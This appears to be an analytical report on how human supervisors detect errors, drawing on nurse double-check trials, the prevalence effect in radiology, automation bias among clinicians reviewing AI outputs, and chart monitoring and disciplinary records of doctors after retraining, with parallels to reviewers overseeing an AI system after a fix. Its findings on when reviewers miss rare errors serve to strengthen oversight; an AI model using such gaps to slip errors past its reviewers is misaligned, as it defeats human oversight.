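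When a doctor returns to work after a serious error, the easiest way to improve supervision is probably to add a question about that specific error to the evaluation form. An evaluator who must answer "Did the doctor check the allergy record before prescribing?" can't accidentally leave the matter out.

### A second person checking a drug

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, each nurse verifies the drug, dose and other details without hearing what the other has found. The best test of this practice is a randomised simulation published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs across 41 two-hour sessions. They prepared and gave 1,160 doses, checking some alone and some as a pair, and had 640 opportunities to detect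 a planted error.

The last column of the table gives the rate a pair would reach if each nurse did as well as when alone and their misses were independent. A nurse working alone missed about a third of the errors, so such a pair would miss about a ninth.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by two nurses | Two nurses, if their misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
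| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

Experienced nurses came close to this ideal. Less experienced nurses gained nothing from the second check, and the apparent drop in their results could easily be due to chance. The trial found signs of social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when sharing a task. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair, knowing that someone else would check after them. The double check also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

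A hospital that adds a second reviewer for a doctor on probation shouldn't assume that the two reviewers' sensitivities combine as the formula predicts. Two reviewers who each catch two-thirds of errors may together catch little more than three-quarters. The same applies to an AI company whose reviewers know that another team will check the output later.

Sensitivity also varies greatly with the kind of error. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) tested emergency and critical care nurses in a simulated case of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to *Independent Double Checks*, an article from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a single check caught 54% of wrong vials and a double check caught all of them. For doses that were wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and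 33%. A nurse can recognise a wrong vial just by comparing two labels, but may not notice a wrong dose without repeating the calculation.

Specific prompts help people catch errors that can be found by comparing two things. ISMP also describes a 2010 simulation in which nurses used a checklist to verify a colleague's work. They noticed 80% of wrong-patient errors when prompted to check the patient's identity, and 15% without the prompt. But they caught none of 30 errors of clinical judgement, where the order itself was unsuitable for the patient, even when the checklist told them to stop and ask whether the order made sense, because that reminder was too general to direct them to anything in particular.

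People can miss errors even when the check is a simple comparison. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, found that only 55% of participants identified a documented allergy, though doctors did better than nurses and healthcare assistants. The median participant carried out one of the seven items in the double check. The supervisor of the doctor who prescribed penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy therefore has reason to search the allergy field in every chart, rather than rely on noticing a conflict while reading the chart through.

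Pharmacy research has found much higher detection rates. ISMP cites a 2001 experiment in which Grasha and colleagues put artificial errors into medication carts and sample orders. Independent checks caught 95% of them, and neither workload nor time on shift affected the result. ISMP calculates that a check this good would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The calculation is correct, but the nursing trials suggest that few bedside checks catch 95% of errors.

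Whether a second checker catches an error depends partly on what caused it. ISMP notes that a second checker will usually catch a random slip, such as a miscalculation, because another person is unlikely to make the same one. But if a confusing label caused the error, it can mislead both people. A reviewer who reads only a doctor's own notes has a similar problem, since the notes may be wrong or incomplete in the same way as the decision.

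In everyday practice, checks are also less independent than in trials. At a Sydney children's hospital, observers watched 3,563 drug administrations for which hospital policy required independent double checks. Nurses did an independent check in 1% of them. In over 92%, two nurses checked the drug, but one told the other something about what to expect. The error rate in these cases was about the same as without a complete double check. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of the evidence from hospitals, found only 13 studies, ten of them observational.

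### Missing what is rare

In most of these experiments, errors were common and participants had good reason to expect them. But someone supervising a doctor who has returned to work after retraining may read hundreds of charts that contain no repeat error. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that measured the effect in visual search. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Older research showed that people overlook rare signals that appear briefly on a display, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that radiologists can look at an image for as long as they like. Inattention at the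 wrong moment therefore doesn't fully explain their misses.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on experts doing their ordinary jobs. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists at a US hospital. They added them slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where they knew that they were in a study and half the cases had cancer.

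At work, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, compared with 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so those seven were clearly visible.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory session differed from ordinary work in more than the number of cancers. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, since the radiologists should have been more careful with what they believed were real patients. The errors also changed in the direction laboratory research predicts. When cancers were rare, radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases, compared with 27% when cancers were common, although that difference could be due to chance.

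This pattern suggests that the radiologists' eyesight and knowledge stayed the same while their threshold for raising a concern went up. People who rarely find anything become less willing to call an ambiguous image abnormal, and they stop searching sooner. Evans and colleagues consider this sensible in most of life, where, for example, a strange light in the sky is probably not a flying saucer. In supervision, the higher threshold is a poor tradeoff because missing a repeat error usually does far more harm than taking a second look at a good chart.

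Both experiments used images, so the size of the effect could differ for a supervisor who reads charts or approves an AI system's messages.

### Checking an AI system's work

An AI system's output suggests an answer to the person approving it, which adds a source of error. This error is called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

The experiment closest to everyday approval work is by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, a doctor failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was left uncorrected by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected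 all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

A doctor who reads every draft but catches one-third of the wrong ones would let an average of two wrong replies reach patients before catching one. Errors were also frequent in this experiment, appearing in more than one draft in five. If the prevalence effect applies to text, doctors would miss a larger share of the errors from a system that seldom makes them.

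People can catch far more errors in other kinds of draft. *For the record*, a September 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often produces a sentence that makes no sense, which may make it easier to notice than a fluent but mistaken reply. Omissions are harder to find, according to the same review, because the reader must notice that something is missing.

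A wrong suggestion beside the image can also mislead radiologists. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

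| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten correct suggestions were enough to set up this effect, or at least did not prevent it. An AI system that returns to service after a fix could easily give its reviewers thousands of correct outputs before the first repeat error. But experimenters can make planted errors as subtle as they like, and a real system's mistakes may be more obvious.

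Newer trials have used real language models, which generate text in response to a question. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors who know about AI errors are still vulnerable to them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the trial gave six fictitious cases to 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o if they wished, and about 70% did. One group received error-free advice. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's advice, and those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course had not made them immune to the errors.

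Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at when doctors defer to an AI's answer. Their system, CORA, searches medical literature and answers with citations, and ran on Meta's Llama-4 Scout for the trial. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. The researchers knew the right answers but planted no errors, so any mistakes in CORA's answers were the model's own.

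The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which is a good result for a diagnostic aid. The 48 cases in which the doctor was right and CORA was wrong show how well doctors catch the system's errors. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 65%.

Doctors resisted CORA's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no source supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors whom the answer had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. Trusting the citations was reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, against 65.8% of the others. But a cue that usually indicates a correct answer will mislead people when the answer is wrong, which is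 when a supervisor most needs them to object.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the harm. The paper also describes randomised trials in which doctors worked with a language model. In a trial of patient management by Goh and colleagues (2025), doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) found no clear advantage for doctors and AI together over AI alone, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. If doctors reliably noticed a model's mistakes and left its correct answers alone, doctors with AI should have outperformed AI alone.

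*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a counterexample, a crossover trial in which the same pathologists reviewed cases with and without help from a model called PulmoFoundation. The model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. Pathologists did worse with AI than without it in 32 observations, and only 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 are a tenth of the model's errors, a far better result than the mammogram experiment's, so rare errors don't always get past human reviewers. But the count of 12 leaves out wrong predictions on cases that the pathologist would have misread anyway, and in supervision those errors also get through.

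Reviewers of AI output therefore noticed between about one error in three and perhaps nine in ten. A company cannot apply a figure for *s* from this literature to its own reviewers. It has to measure their sensitivity on its own task, with errors like the one that led to the restriction.

### How a successful fix makes reviewers less sensitive

A good fix makes the error rarer, which makes reviewers more likely to miss it, both through the prevalence effect and because they come to trust the system more. In an October 2026 survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used AI to draft documents reported checking an average of 70% of the content. Those who trusted the tools more checked less of it, and those who had seen the tools make errors checked more. The survey can't establish causation, and some clinicians may have skipped only the safe passages. But if seeing errors keeps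 people careful, they will gradually become less careful once a system stops making visible errors.

Unread text lowers the sampling fraction, *q*, even when company policy says that someone reads everything. Suppose an AI system makes a certain error in 10% of its drafts, and reviewers read every draft and notice 84% of the errors, as participants did in the laboratory search when a tenth of images had a target. On average, they will catch the first error after 12 drafts. A fix then cuts the error rate to 1%. If the reviewers stayed equally careful, the average wait would grow to 119 drafts because there are fewer errors. If they read only 70% of the drafts and noticed 70% of the errors in them, it would grow to 204 drafts.

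The borrowed percentages come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration. The public is still better off after such a fix, since uncaught errors fall by two-thirds, from 16 in 1,000 drafts to about five. But the caught errors in the company's log fall by 94%, from 84 to about five, so anyone who judges the fix by that log will overestimate its effect. A run of drafts with no caught errors is also weaker evidence of a low error rate, because the upper limit on that rate is about twice what it would be with perfect reviewers.

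Better models should have a similar effect. Chanda and colleagues tested CORA with several models on questions from recent case reports, and it answered 62.2% correctly with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5. A reviewer of the GPT-5 version would see about half as many wrong answers. The trials of doctors have mostly used older models such as GPT-4o, so they may overstate how often reviewers of current systems see errors and therefore how alert those reviewers stay.

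Warning reviewers helps a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, published in April 2026, reports an experiment in which people classified samples with biased AI advice. Of those warned about AI errors, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the warned group did not give a significantly higher estimate of the AI's error rate, and saying afterwards that one noticed errors is easier than catching a particular error in time. Each correct output that follows a warning given on the first day of supervision can also weaken the warning's effect.

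### Planting errors during live supervision

Airport security uses a more persistent reminder called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If the screener flags the picture, the software reveals that it was a test. Otherwise, it reports the miss. A hospital could similarly mix fictitious charts with a returning doctor's, and an AI company could mix faulty drafts with those waiting for approval.

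Evans and colleagues showed that this is possible in medicine and suggested it as a routine audit. Their planted mammograms had fictitious names and record numbers, and the system blocked any official report on them. The radiologists had all agreed beforehand to take part, but they learned that a case was a test only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. The researchers describe preparing the cases as challenging, but a hospital that did it regularly could reuse its methods.

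The main difficulty is the small number of planted errors each person sees. The practice as a whole caught 35 of 50 planted cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 56% to 81%. Each radiologist saw an average of only eight planted cases, about four of them with cancer. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, someone who catches all four could still have a true sensitivity as low as 47%. To show with 95% confidence that a supervisor notices more than 80% of errors, a hospital must plant 14 errors and the supervisor must catch them all. To show more than 90%, it must plant 29, again with no misses. An AI company with a busy approval queue could plant that many in a day, but testing a supervisor who reads ten charts a month would take years unless most of the charts were fakes.

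Planting enough errors to keep people alert is harder than planting enough to measure their performance. If 1% of charts contain a real error, a hospital must add about ten faulty charts to every hundred to raise the share to 10%. In Wolfe's laboratory, that change cut misses from 30% to 16%. But Evans and colleagues rejected this approach for mammograms, because radiologists would have realised at once that something was wrong. A supervisor who knows that most errors are fake may flag them quickly but take longer to believe that a real one matters. Evans and colleagues mention a gentler option from laboratory research, in which people see a burst of images with many targets just before they search for rare ones. A supervisor could spend ten minutes on a practice set full of allergy errors before opening the real charts, but nobody has yet shown that this works in supervision.

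The planted errors must also resemble the index failure. In the sepsis simulation, a single nurse caught 54% of one kind of error and 9% of another, so results from a test with wrong vials would have been almost useless for predicting how often a nurse catches wrong doses. Some index failures can't be planted, such as a slip of the surgeon's hand during a real operation. Video or simulation can test whether a proctor would recognise the slip, but not whether the proctor would speak up in time.

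The largest gap in these experiments is timing. Most lasted no more than a few hours and recorded whether a person noticed an error in front of them. They did not measure how many cases went by before somebody looked at the right one, or how long a supervisor who suspected a pattern waited before telling anyone. Live planting could fill much of this gap if staff scattered the errors across all cases, including those the supervisor might never open. The share caught would then measure *q* and *s* together, which isn't possible in a test where the supervisor has to read everything.

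Staff could also record when they planted each error and when the supervisor reported it. To measure action delay, they would have to let the report go through the usual channels to a manager who doesn't know the error is fake. Someone would need to be ready to step in before the manager restricts a doctor who has done nothing wrong.

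## Chart reviews of doctors who returned to practice

Chart reviews of doctors who have returned to work show how often substandard care turns up over months of real supervision, which most experiments with planted errors do not. The most useful figures come from the Center for Personalized Education for Professionals (CPEP), a US non-profit that assesses and retrains doctors and reviews their charts for licensing boards.

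CPEP's 2022 study, *Competence Assessment and Structured Educational Remediation*, covers 34 doctors whose practice CPEP monitored between January 2010 and June 2019. Boards had referred 32 of them and hospitals had referred the other two, mainly over substandard care. Thirteen had already completed CPEP's assessment and retraining, while the other 21 went straight into monitoring.

The retraining takes 6 to 18 months, and the doctor usually stays in practice throughout. CPEP first tests the doctor's knowledge, clinical reasoning, communication and record-keeping, then writes a plan to correct the weaknesses it finds. The doctor takes courses and meets a local specialist in the same field, usually twice a month, to review patients' records. Monitoring consists of chart review by a doctor from the same specialty, without teaching.

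### How the monitors judged the charts

CPEP picks the monitors and selects the charts by a standard protocol, which should prevent doctors from submitting only their best work. It did not tell the monitors about a doctor's disciplinary history or whether the doctor had been through retraining. The monitors must have guessed that a doctor being monitored was in some kind of trouble, but they had no obvious way to favour one group over the other.

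Each chart received one of four ratings: the care met the standard, met it with qualifications, failed to meet it, or was too poorly documented to judge. Every failing chart went to a second reviewer, and CPEP's medical director settled any disagreement. In later data from the same programme, the two reviewers agreed on about 87% of failing charts.

This procedure protects doctors from a harsh or careless monitor. It protects patients less, because a chart that the first monitor wrongly passed never got a second reading. CPEP also didn't plant errors in the charts as a test, so nobody knows what share of errors the monitors caught.

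| | Monitoring only | Retraining, then monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21 | 13 |
| Average time in monitoring | 10 months | 19 months |
| Charts reviewed | 858 | 1,215 |
| Care below standard | 118 (14%) | 36 (3%) |
| Too poorly documented to judge | 173 (20%) | 67 (6%) |

Charts from doctors without retraining were 4.64 times as likely to fail as charts from retrained doctors. Even so, the retrained doctors averaged nearly three failing charts each during monitoring. The study had no comparison group of doctors who had never been in trouble, so it can't show whether 3% is normal.

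### How soon a failing chart turns up

The study doesn't say when the failing charts appeared, but its totals allow a rough estimate:

1. Twenty-one doctors monitored for an average of 10 months make 210 doctor-months. Dividing 858 charts by 210 gives about 4.1 charts per doctor per month. For the retrained group, 1,215 charts over 247 doctor-months gives about 4.9.
2. In the first group, one chart in 7.3 failed. In the retrained group, it was one in 33.8.
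3. At 4.1 charts a month, a monitor would expect to reach the first failing chart after 1.8 months. At 4.9 a month, a monitor of a retrained doctor would expect to wait 6.9 months.

The board may learn of a failing chart later than that. According to CPEP's *Practice Monitoring Program*, a page for doctors and boards, chart reviews start monthly and progress to quarterly, and reports generally go out once a quarter. If the board relies only on the quarterly report, it would typically learn of a first failing chart after about three months for doctors who have not retrained and nine months for those who have. Some doctors would get a clean first report by luck. At these rates, the chance of three months without a failing chart is about 16% without retraining and 64% with it.

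A general practitioner who sees 20 patients a day has about 400 appointments a month, so a monitor who reads four charts a month would check about 1% of them. When the monitor found the first failing chart, after about two months, a doctor with a 14% failure rate would already have given substandard care about 100 times. By the earlier formulas, the figure for a retrained doctor is not much lower, about 80, even though the wait is almost four times as long.

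The estimate assumes that failures were spread evenly across the doctors in each group. The CPEP study did not analyse its charts doctor by doctor, so nobody can check this. Suppose half the doctors in the first group failed on 24% of their charts and half on 4%. The overall rate would still be 14%, but monitors would catch the worse half after about a month and the other half after six.

Performance may have varied within the retrained group, since three of the 13 doctors had to stay in monitoring longer because their ratings worried a board. If those three had produced all 36 failing charts, their failure rate would have been about 13%, almost the same as in the group without retraining. Their monitors would have found a first failing chart in under two months, and the other ten doctors would have had none, so a seven-month wait would not have been accurate for any doctor in the group.

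The estimate also assumes that monitors noticed every failure. The 118 failing charts are only those the monitors noticed, so if they missed half of all failures, the wait for the first noticed failure would stay the same. But the real failure rate would be twice as high, and about 200 cases of substandard care would have occurred during that wait instead of 100.

A failing chart also doesn't necessarily contain a repeat error. The monitors rated the overall quality of care, so a doctor whose original error was a missed cancer could fail for managing a case of diabetes badly. If one failing chart in five involved the original kind of error, the expected wait for a repeat would be about nine months in the first group and nearly three years in the second. Monitoring usually lasts 12 to 18 months, so most monitors of retrained doctors would never see a repeat error.

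### Whether the retraining caused the difference

CPEP concludes that its retraining is effective and that the improvement lasts. The gap between 14% and 3% is large, and the monitors did not know which doctors had retrained. But boards decided who had to retrain, so doctors were not assigned to the two groups at random, and CPEP had no data on how good the doctors in each group were when they started.

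CPEP argues that this bias would probably make its programme look less effective than it is, because boards are more likely to order retraining for the doctors who seem worst. That is plausible, but boards may also reserve retraining for doctors they think can improve, which would have the opposite effect.

A more serious problem is that the retrained group includes only doctors who finished. To finish, they had to satisfy an independent reviewer that their charts were up to standard, and the study then used much the same test to measure success. Such a filter can lower the failure rate even if the teaching achieves nothing. Suppose doctors in the same mixed group, half with a 24% failure rate and half with 4%, had to produce ten clean charts in a row on the first attempt. About two-thirds of the better doctors would pass, but only 6% of the worse ones. The average failure rate among those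 who passed would be just under 6%, down from 14% for the whole group. CPEP doesn't report how many doctors started retraining and dropped out or failed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The retrained doctors also spent almost twice as long in monitoring, on average, so more of their charts came from later months. If doctors improve because someone is reading their charts, this would make the retrained group look better. CPEP did not examine how ratings changed over time. It also did not record whether doctors in the other group took courses elsewhere. Such courses would have narrowed the gap. The groups differed in one measured respect, the type of medical degree, but adjusting for it made no significant difference.

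The evidence is weaker than the number of charts suggests, because retraining applies to doctors and there were only 34 of them. A few exceptionally good or bad doctors could shift a group's average considerably, although CPEP reports that removing outliers did not change the results significantly.

The retraining probably did some good, but the study can't show how much of the fourfold difference it caused. A hospital planning supervision for a doctor who has completed the programme can still use the 3% figure as a starting guess, whether the low rate comes from the teaching or from selection. But it can't assume that sending all its struggling doctors to the programme would bring their failure rates down to 3%.

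### When the notes are too poor to judge

In the group without retraining, monitors couldn't judge the care in one chart out of five. They spent time on those charts but couldn't catch clinical errors in them, which reduced the effective sample from 4.1 charts a month to 3.3.

Leaving out the unreadable charts raises the failure rate to 17% in the first group (118 of 685) and leaves it at 3% in the retrained group (36 of 1,148). CPEP suspects that at least some of the undocumented care was substandard, in which case the true gap would be wider. The failure rates would be 14% and 3% if none of it was substandard, and 34% and 8% if all of it was. Missing notes can't explain the whole difference, because the retrained doctors would still have the lower rate (8% against 14%) if all their undocumented care was substandard and none of the first group's was.

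Missing notes reduce detection just as a drop in supervisor sensitivity would. Even a monitor who caught every error the notes revealed would find only 80% of the substandard cases if undocumented care in the first group was substandard as often as documented care. If all the undocumented care was substandard, the monitor would find 41%. Training the monitor wouldn't help, because the charts don't contain the missing evidence.

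Poor notes can also protect a doctor, because a chart that records a bad decision fails, while one that omits it only counts as undocumented. A board that looks only at failing charts therefore gives doctors a reason to leave bad decisions out. If the monitor instead reported every chart that was either substandard or impossible to judge, the expected wait for a first report would fall from 1.8 months to about three weeks in the first group, and from 6.9 months to 2.4 in the retrained group. Many of those reports would involve nothing worse than sloppy notes. But the monitor could then ask the doctor about the case, or check it against laboratory results and pharmacy records, while people still remember it. Reviewers should treat gaps in an AI system's logs the same way, since they can't clear a decision that the logs don't record.

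Monitoring itself may improve doctors' notes. In the University of California San Diego's Physician Enhancement Program, evaluators audit each doctor's charts every month. Wenghofer, Boal and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Charting Skills of Physicians in Monitored Practice*, followed 77 doctors who had spent at least six months in the program. Evaluators scored features such as the recorded history, physical examination, assessment and treatment from 1 to 9. Scores on all six features tested were significantly higher at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months than in each doctor's first month. Doctors who started with the lowest scores improved most, and those who started near the top hardly changed.

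Some of that pattern would appear even if the doctors had not improved, because a doctor whose first batch of charts happened to be unusually bad will tend to score better the next time. The study had no unmonitored group for comparison, and most of its authors worked for the programme. Still, the gains held up over two years, which chance alone would not easily explain.

Better notes give the supervisor more material in which to find problems, though they do not prove better care. In a presentation to California's medical board, the UC San Diego PACE Program (2017), which runs the scheme, listed as a question for future research whether doctors keep writing better notes once the monitor has gone.

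### Quebec and Ontario

*Competence Assessment and Structured Educational Remediation* summarises checks by two Canadian regulators on doctors after retraining, which produced very different results. In Quebec, Goulet and colleagues studied 94 doctors who completed individual retraining between 1993 and 2004. Other doctors had assessed them within two years before or after the programme by reading 30 to 50 charts and interviewing them about the cases. Between 30% and 40% of the poorly performing doctors improved.

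The assessors considered treatment and follow-up satisfactory for 31% of the doctors before retraining and 67% afterwards. For record-keeping, the share rose from 20% to 54%. Despite these gains, a third of the doctors still fell short on treatment and follow-up after retraining, and almost half still kept unsatisfactory records.

Success on the course itself seems to have been more common. *Remediation of learners struggling with communication skills*, a review by Al-Sheikhly, Östlundh and Arayssi (2020), includes an earlier Quebec study of 305 doctors in which 70% of the retraining activities fully met their objectives, 15% partly met them and 13% failed. The figures from the two Quebec studies are not directly comparable, because this one counted activities and the other counted doctors. Still, meeting the objectives of a course doesn't prove that a doctor now treats patients properly.

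In Ontario, Norton and colleagues followed 81 doctors whose records or care had needed improvement. The doctors received only simple educational help. When assessors returned an average of six years later, all 81 were practising as well as matched doctors having their first assessment.

Simple help in Ontario is unlikely to have worked better than tailored retraining in Quebec. The doctors probably differed in how serious their problems were. *Redeveloping a workplace-based assessment program for physicians using Kane's validity framework* reports that Ontario's regulator assesses a random selection of working doctors each year. Many of the 81 may therefore have had mild problems found in a routine check rather than after a serious error.

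More severe cases have been harder to help. In *Results of remedial continuing medical education in dyscompetent physicians*, Hanna, Premi and Turnbull (2000) describe trying a three-year programme on five moderately to severely incompetent doctors, because such doctors had not improved after ordinary remedial courses. *Competence and Cognitive Difficulty in Physicians* calls the retraining of incompetent doctors "difficult and sometimes impossible". It reports on the screening of 45 doctors to find out whether cognitive impairment could explain why some failed to improve. If it does, more teaching is unlikely to prevent repeat errors, and only supervision or a restriction will protect patients.

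The two provinces also used different standards. Quebec assessed whether a doctor's work was satisfactory, while Ontario assessed whether it was as good as that of similar doctors. An older Ontario study found considerable deficiencies in about 15% of general practitioners and family doctors, so a doctor could match the average there and still belong to a group in which many had problems.

Chance and the passage of time would also have made the Ontario results look better than they were. The first assessment covered only 20 to 30 charts. A doctor who falls short on 10% of charts has about a one in ten chance of falling short on at least five out of 25, or 20%. Many doctors selected for having the worst results will therefore look better at the next assessment, whatever happens in between. Some of the weakest may also have retired or lost their licences during the six years. When the Ontario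 programme reassessed 56 doctors after only 6 to 12 months, 29 of them (52%) had made the recommended improvements, which is much closer to the Quebec results.

Both studies provide little evidence about how quickly relapses are detected, because the assessors visited years apart. A doctor who relapsed in the first year after retraining could have continued for another five years before anyone reviewed the charts again, unless a patient or colleague complained.

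### How little research there is

These few studies make up much of the published research on how doctors practise after retraining. In *Remediation of the Deficiencies of Physicians Across the Continuum From Medical School* (2009), Hauer, Ciccone and colleagues looked for studies that identified a weakness, tried to correct it and then retested the person. Of the 170 articles they examined, 13 qualified. Only four of those concerned practising doctors, all in Canada, and one of the four relied on the doctors' own opinion of whether they had improved. None of the 13 had a comparison group of poor performers who received no retraining. CPEP's study partly filled that gap, which is the main reason to take it seriously despite its flaws.

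More articles have appeared since, but few concern established doctors. *Remediation programmes for practising doctors to restore patient safety* (Price, Brennan and colleagues, 2021) found 114 relevant articles in its main search, of which 66 focused on doctors in training and only 11 on established doctors. Of all the material it included, a third was commentary and less than a third was research. *Post graduate remediation programs in medicine* (Cheong, Quah and colleagues, 2022) drew on 101 articles but excluded doctors who had finished their training. Al-Sheikhly and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of communication skills, and only the Quebec study was of doctors in established practice.

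Results from trainees may not apply to established doctors, who have to give up independence that took years to earn and may resent it. Trainees already work under supervision and expect correction. Price and colleagues conclude that retraining works when it gives doctors insight into their own performance and a reason to change. Because the studies were weak, they built this theory partly from discussions with people who run or have been through such programmes, and they did not test it in a trial.

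Price and colleagues recommend that a doctor in retraining have a supporter who takes no part in judging the outcome, so that the doctor can talk frankly about mistakes. A supervisor responsible for catching repeat errors can't also be that supporter. CPEP partly separates the roles. A local specialist teaches and the monitors only judge, but the specialist also helps decide when retraining is complete.

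Published results may also look better than the full record, because programmes have little incentive to report that their graduates are doing badly. Goulet (2017), in *Remediation and rehabilitation programmes for health professionals*, urged regulators in North America, Europe and elsewhere to publish their long-term follow-up results. *Addressing Recidivism* (2022), the editorial that introduced CPEP's study, still described data on repeat offending by doctors as sparse.

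A larger version of these studies would still not measure detection delay if it reported only totals. CPEP plans to analyse its charts doctor by doctor. If it also published the date of each treatment, failing rating, report to a board and new restriction, other researchers could replace the estimates of two and seven months with measured delays, and see how long boards took to act.

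## Licensing records on repeat discipline and delay

Licensing files are more useful than chart reviews for measuring how long a board takes to act on a bad result, because they record when a complaint arrived and when the board disciplined the doctor. They also show how many doctors were disciplined again.

### Repeat rates of 6.8% and 35%

The Washington Medical Commission licenses doctors and physician assistants in Washington State. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022), a review of the commission's own cases, reports that it disciplined 975 of them between 2008 and 2020, 66 of them (6.8%) more than once. That figure is approximate because the study counts only 1,011 disciplinary events, which means at most 36 clinicians could have been disciplined more than once.

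Almost half of the repeat discipline (48%) was for breaking an earlier order. That can mean treating patients the order barred the doctor from treating, or just filing a form late. Without those cases, the repeat rate would be about 3.5%.

A national study found a rate five times as high. Arnhart, Wenghofer and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Discipline*, used the FSMB's records to follow 4,061 doctors whom boards first disciplined between 2011 and 2015. Within five years, 1,426 of them (35%) received another sanction.

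Differences in follow-up time explain little of this gap. The Washington study stopped in 2020, so a clinician first disciplined in 2008 had 12 years to be disciplined again, while one first disciplined in 2019 had about a year. But if first actions were spread evenly across the period, and Washington's clinicians were disciplined again at the national rate for five years and never after that, about 28% would still have had a second action by 2020.

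The two studies also started with different groups. The national sample consisted of doctors whose first sanction restricted their licence, put them on probation or imposed conditions. Washington's study included informal agreements in which the clinician admitted no wrongdoing, and 71.5% of the penalties it counted were reprimands. Doctors with heavier sanctions have probably done something worse, and they have more conditions to break. *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022) cites an earlier study in which 9.7% of doctors with mild sanctions reoffended, compared with more than 20% of those with medium or severe ones.

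Differences in what counts as a repeat may widen the gap further. When one state disciplines a doctor, other states where the doctor holds a licence often do the same. In a national database, these follow-on actions can count as repeats unless researchers remove them, while a single state's files mainly show its own decisions. Both studies also count any new offence, so neither rate measures the chance that a doctor will repeat the original error.

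### Compulsory courses

Arnhart and colleagues wanted to know whether compulsory courses reduce repeat discipline. Boards had ordered 1,449 of the 4,061 doctors to take one. Among the doctors who received another sanction, 27% had been under such an order, compared with 40% of those who did not. These figures imply that about 27% of doctors with a compulsory course got into trouble again, against about 40% of doctors without one. (The two pairs of percentages match by coincidence.)

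After adjusting for several characteristics of the doctors, the researchers found an odds ratio of 0.597 for repeat discipline. ACEHP Almanac's summary of the published version gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.513 to 0.696. The odds were about 40% lower with a course, but the reduction in risk is smaller. If 40% of doctors would reoffend without a course, this odds ratio means that about 28% would with one, a cut of less than a third.

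Even that result may not be due entirely to the courses. Boards decided who took one, and they may have ordered courses for doctors with poor records and drug tests for doctors with addictions. Frequent testing gives a doctor many more chances to fail. Orders also tend to combine a course with monitoring, therapy or supervision, any of which could have contributed to the result.

### How long Washington took to act

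In Washington, a second disciplinary action came an average of 565 days after the complaint that led to it. For the 11 clinicians who received a third, the average was 632 days. Most of this is action delay, because someone had already recognised a problem and told the commission. The full delay is longer, because it also includes the time between the error and the complaint, which the study does not report.

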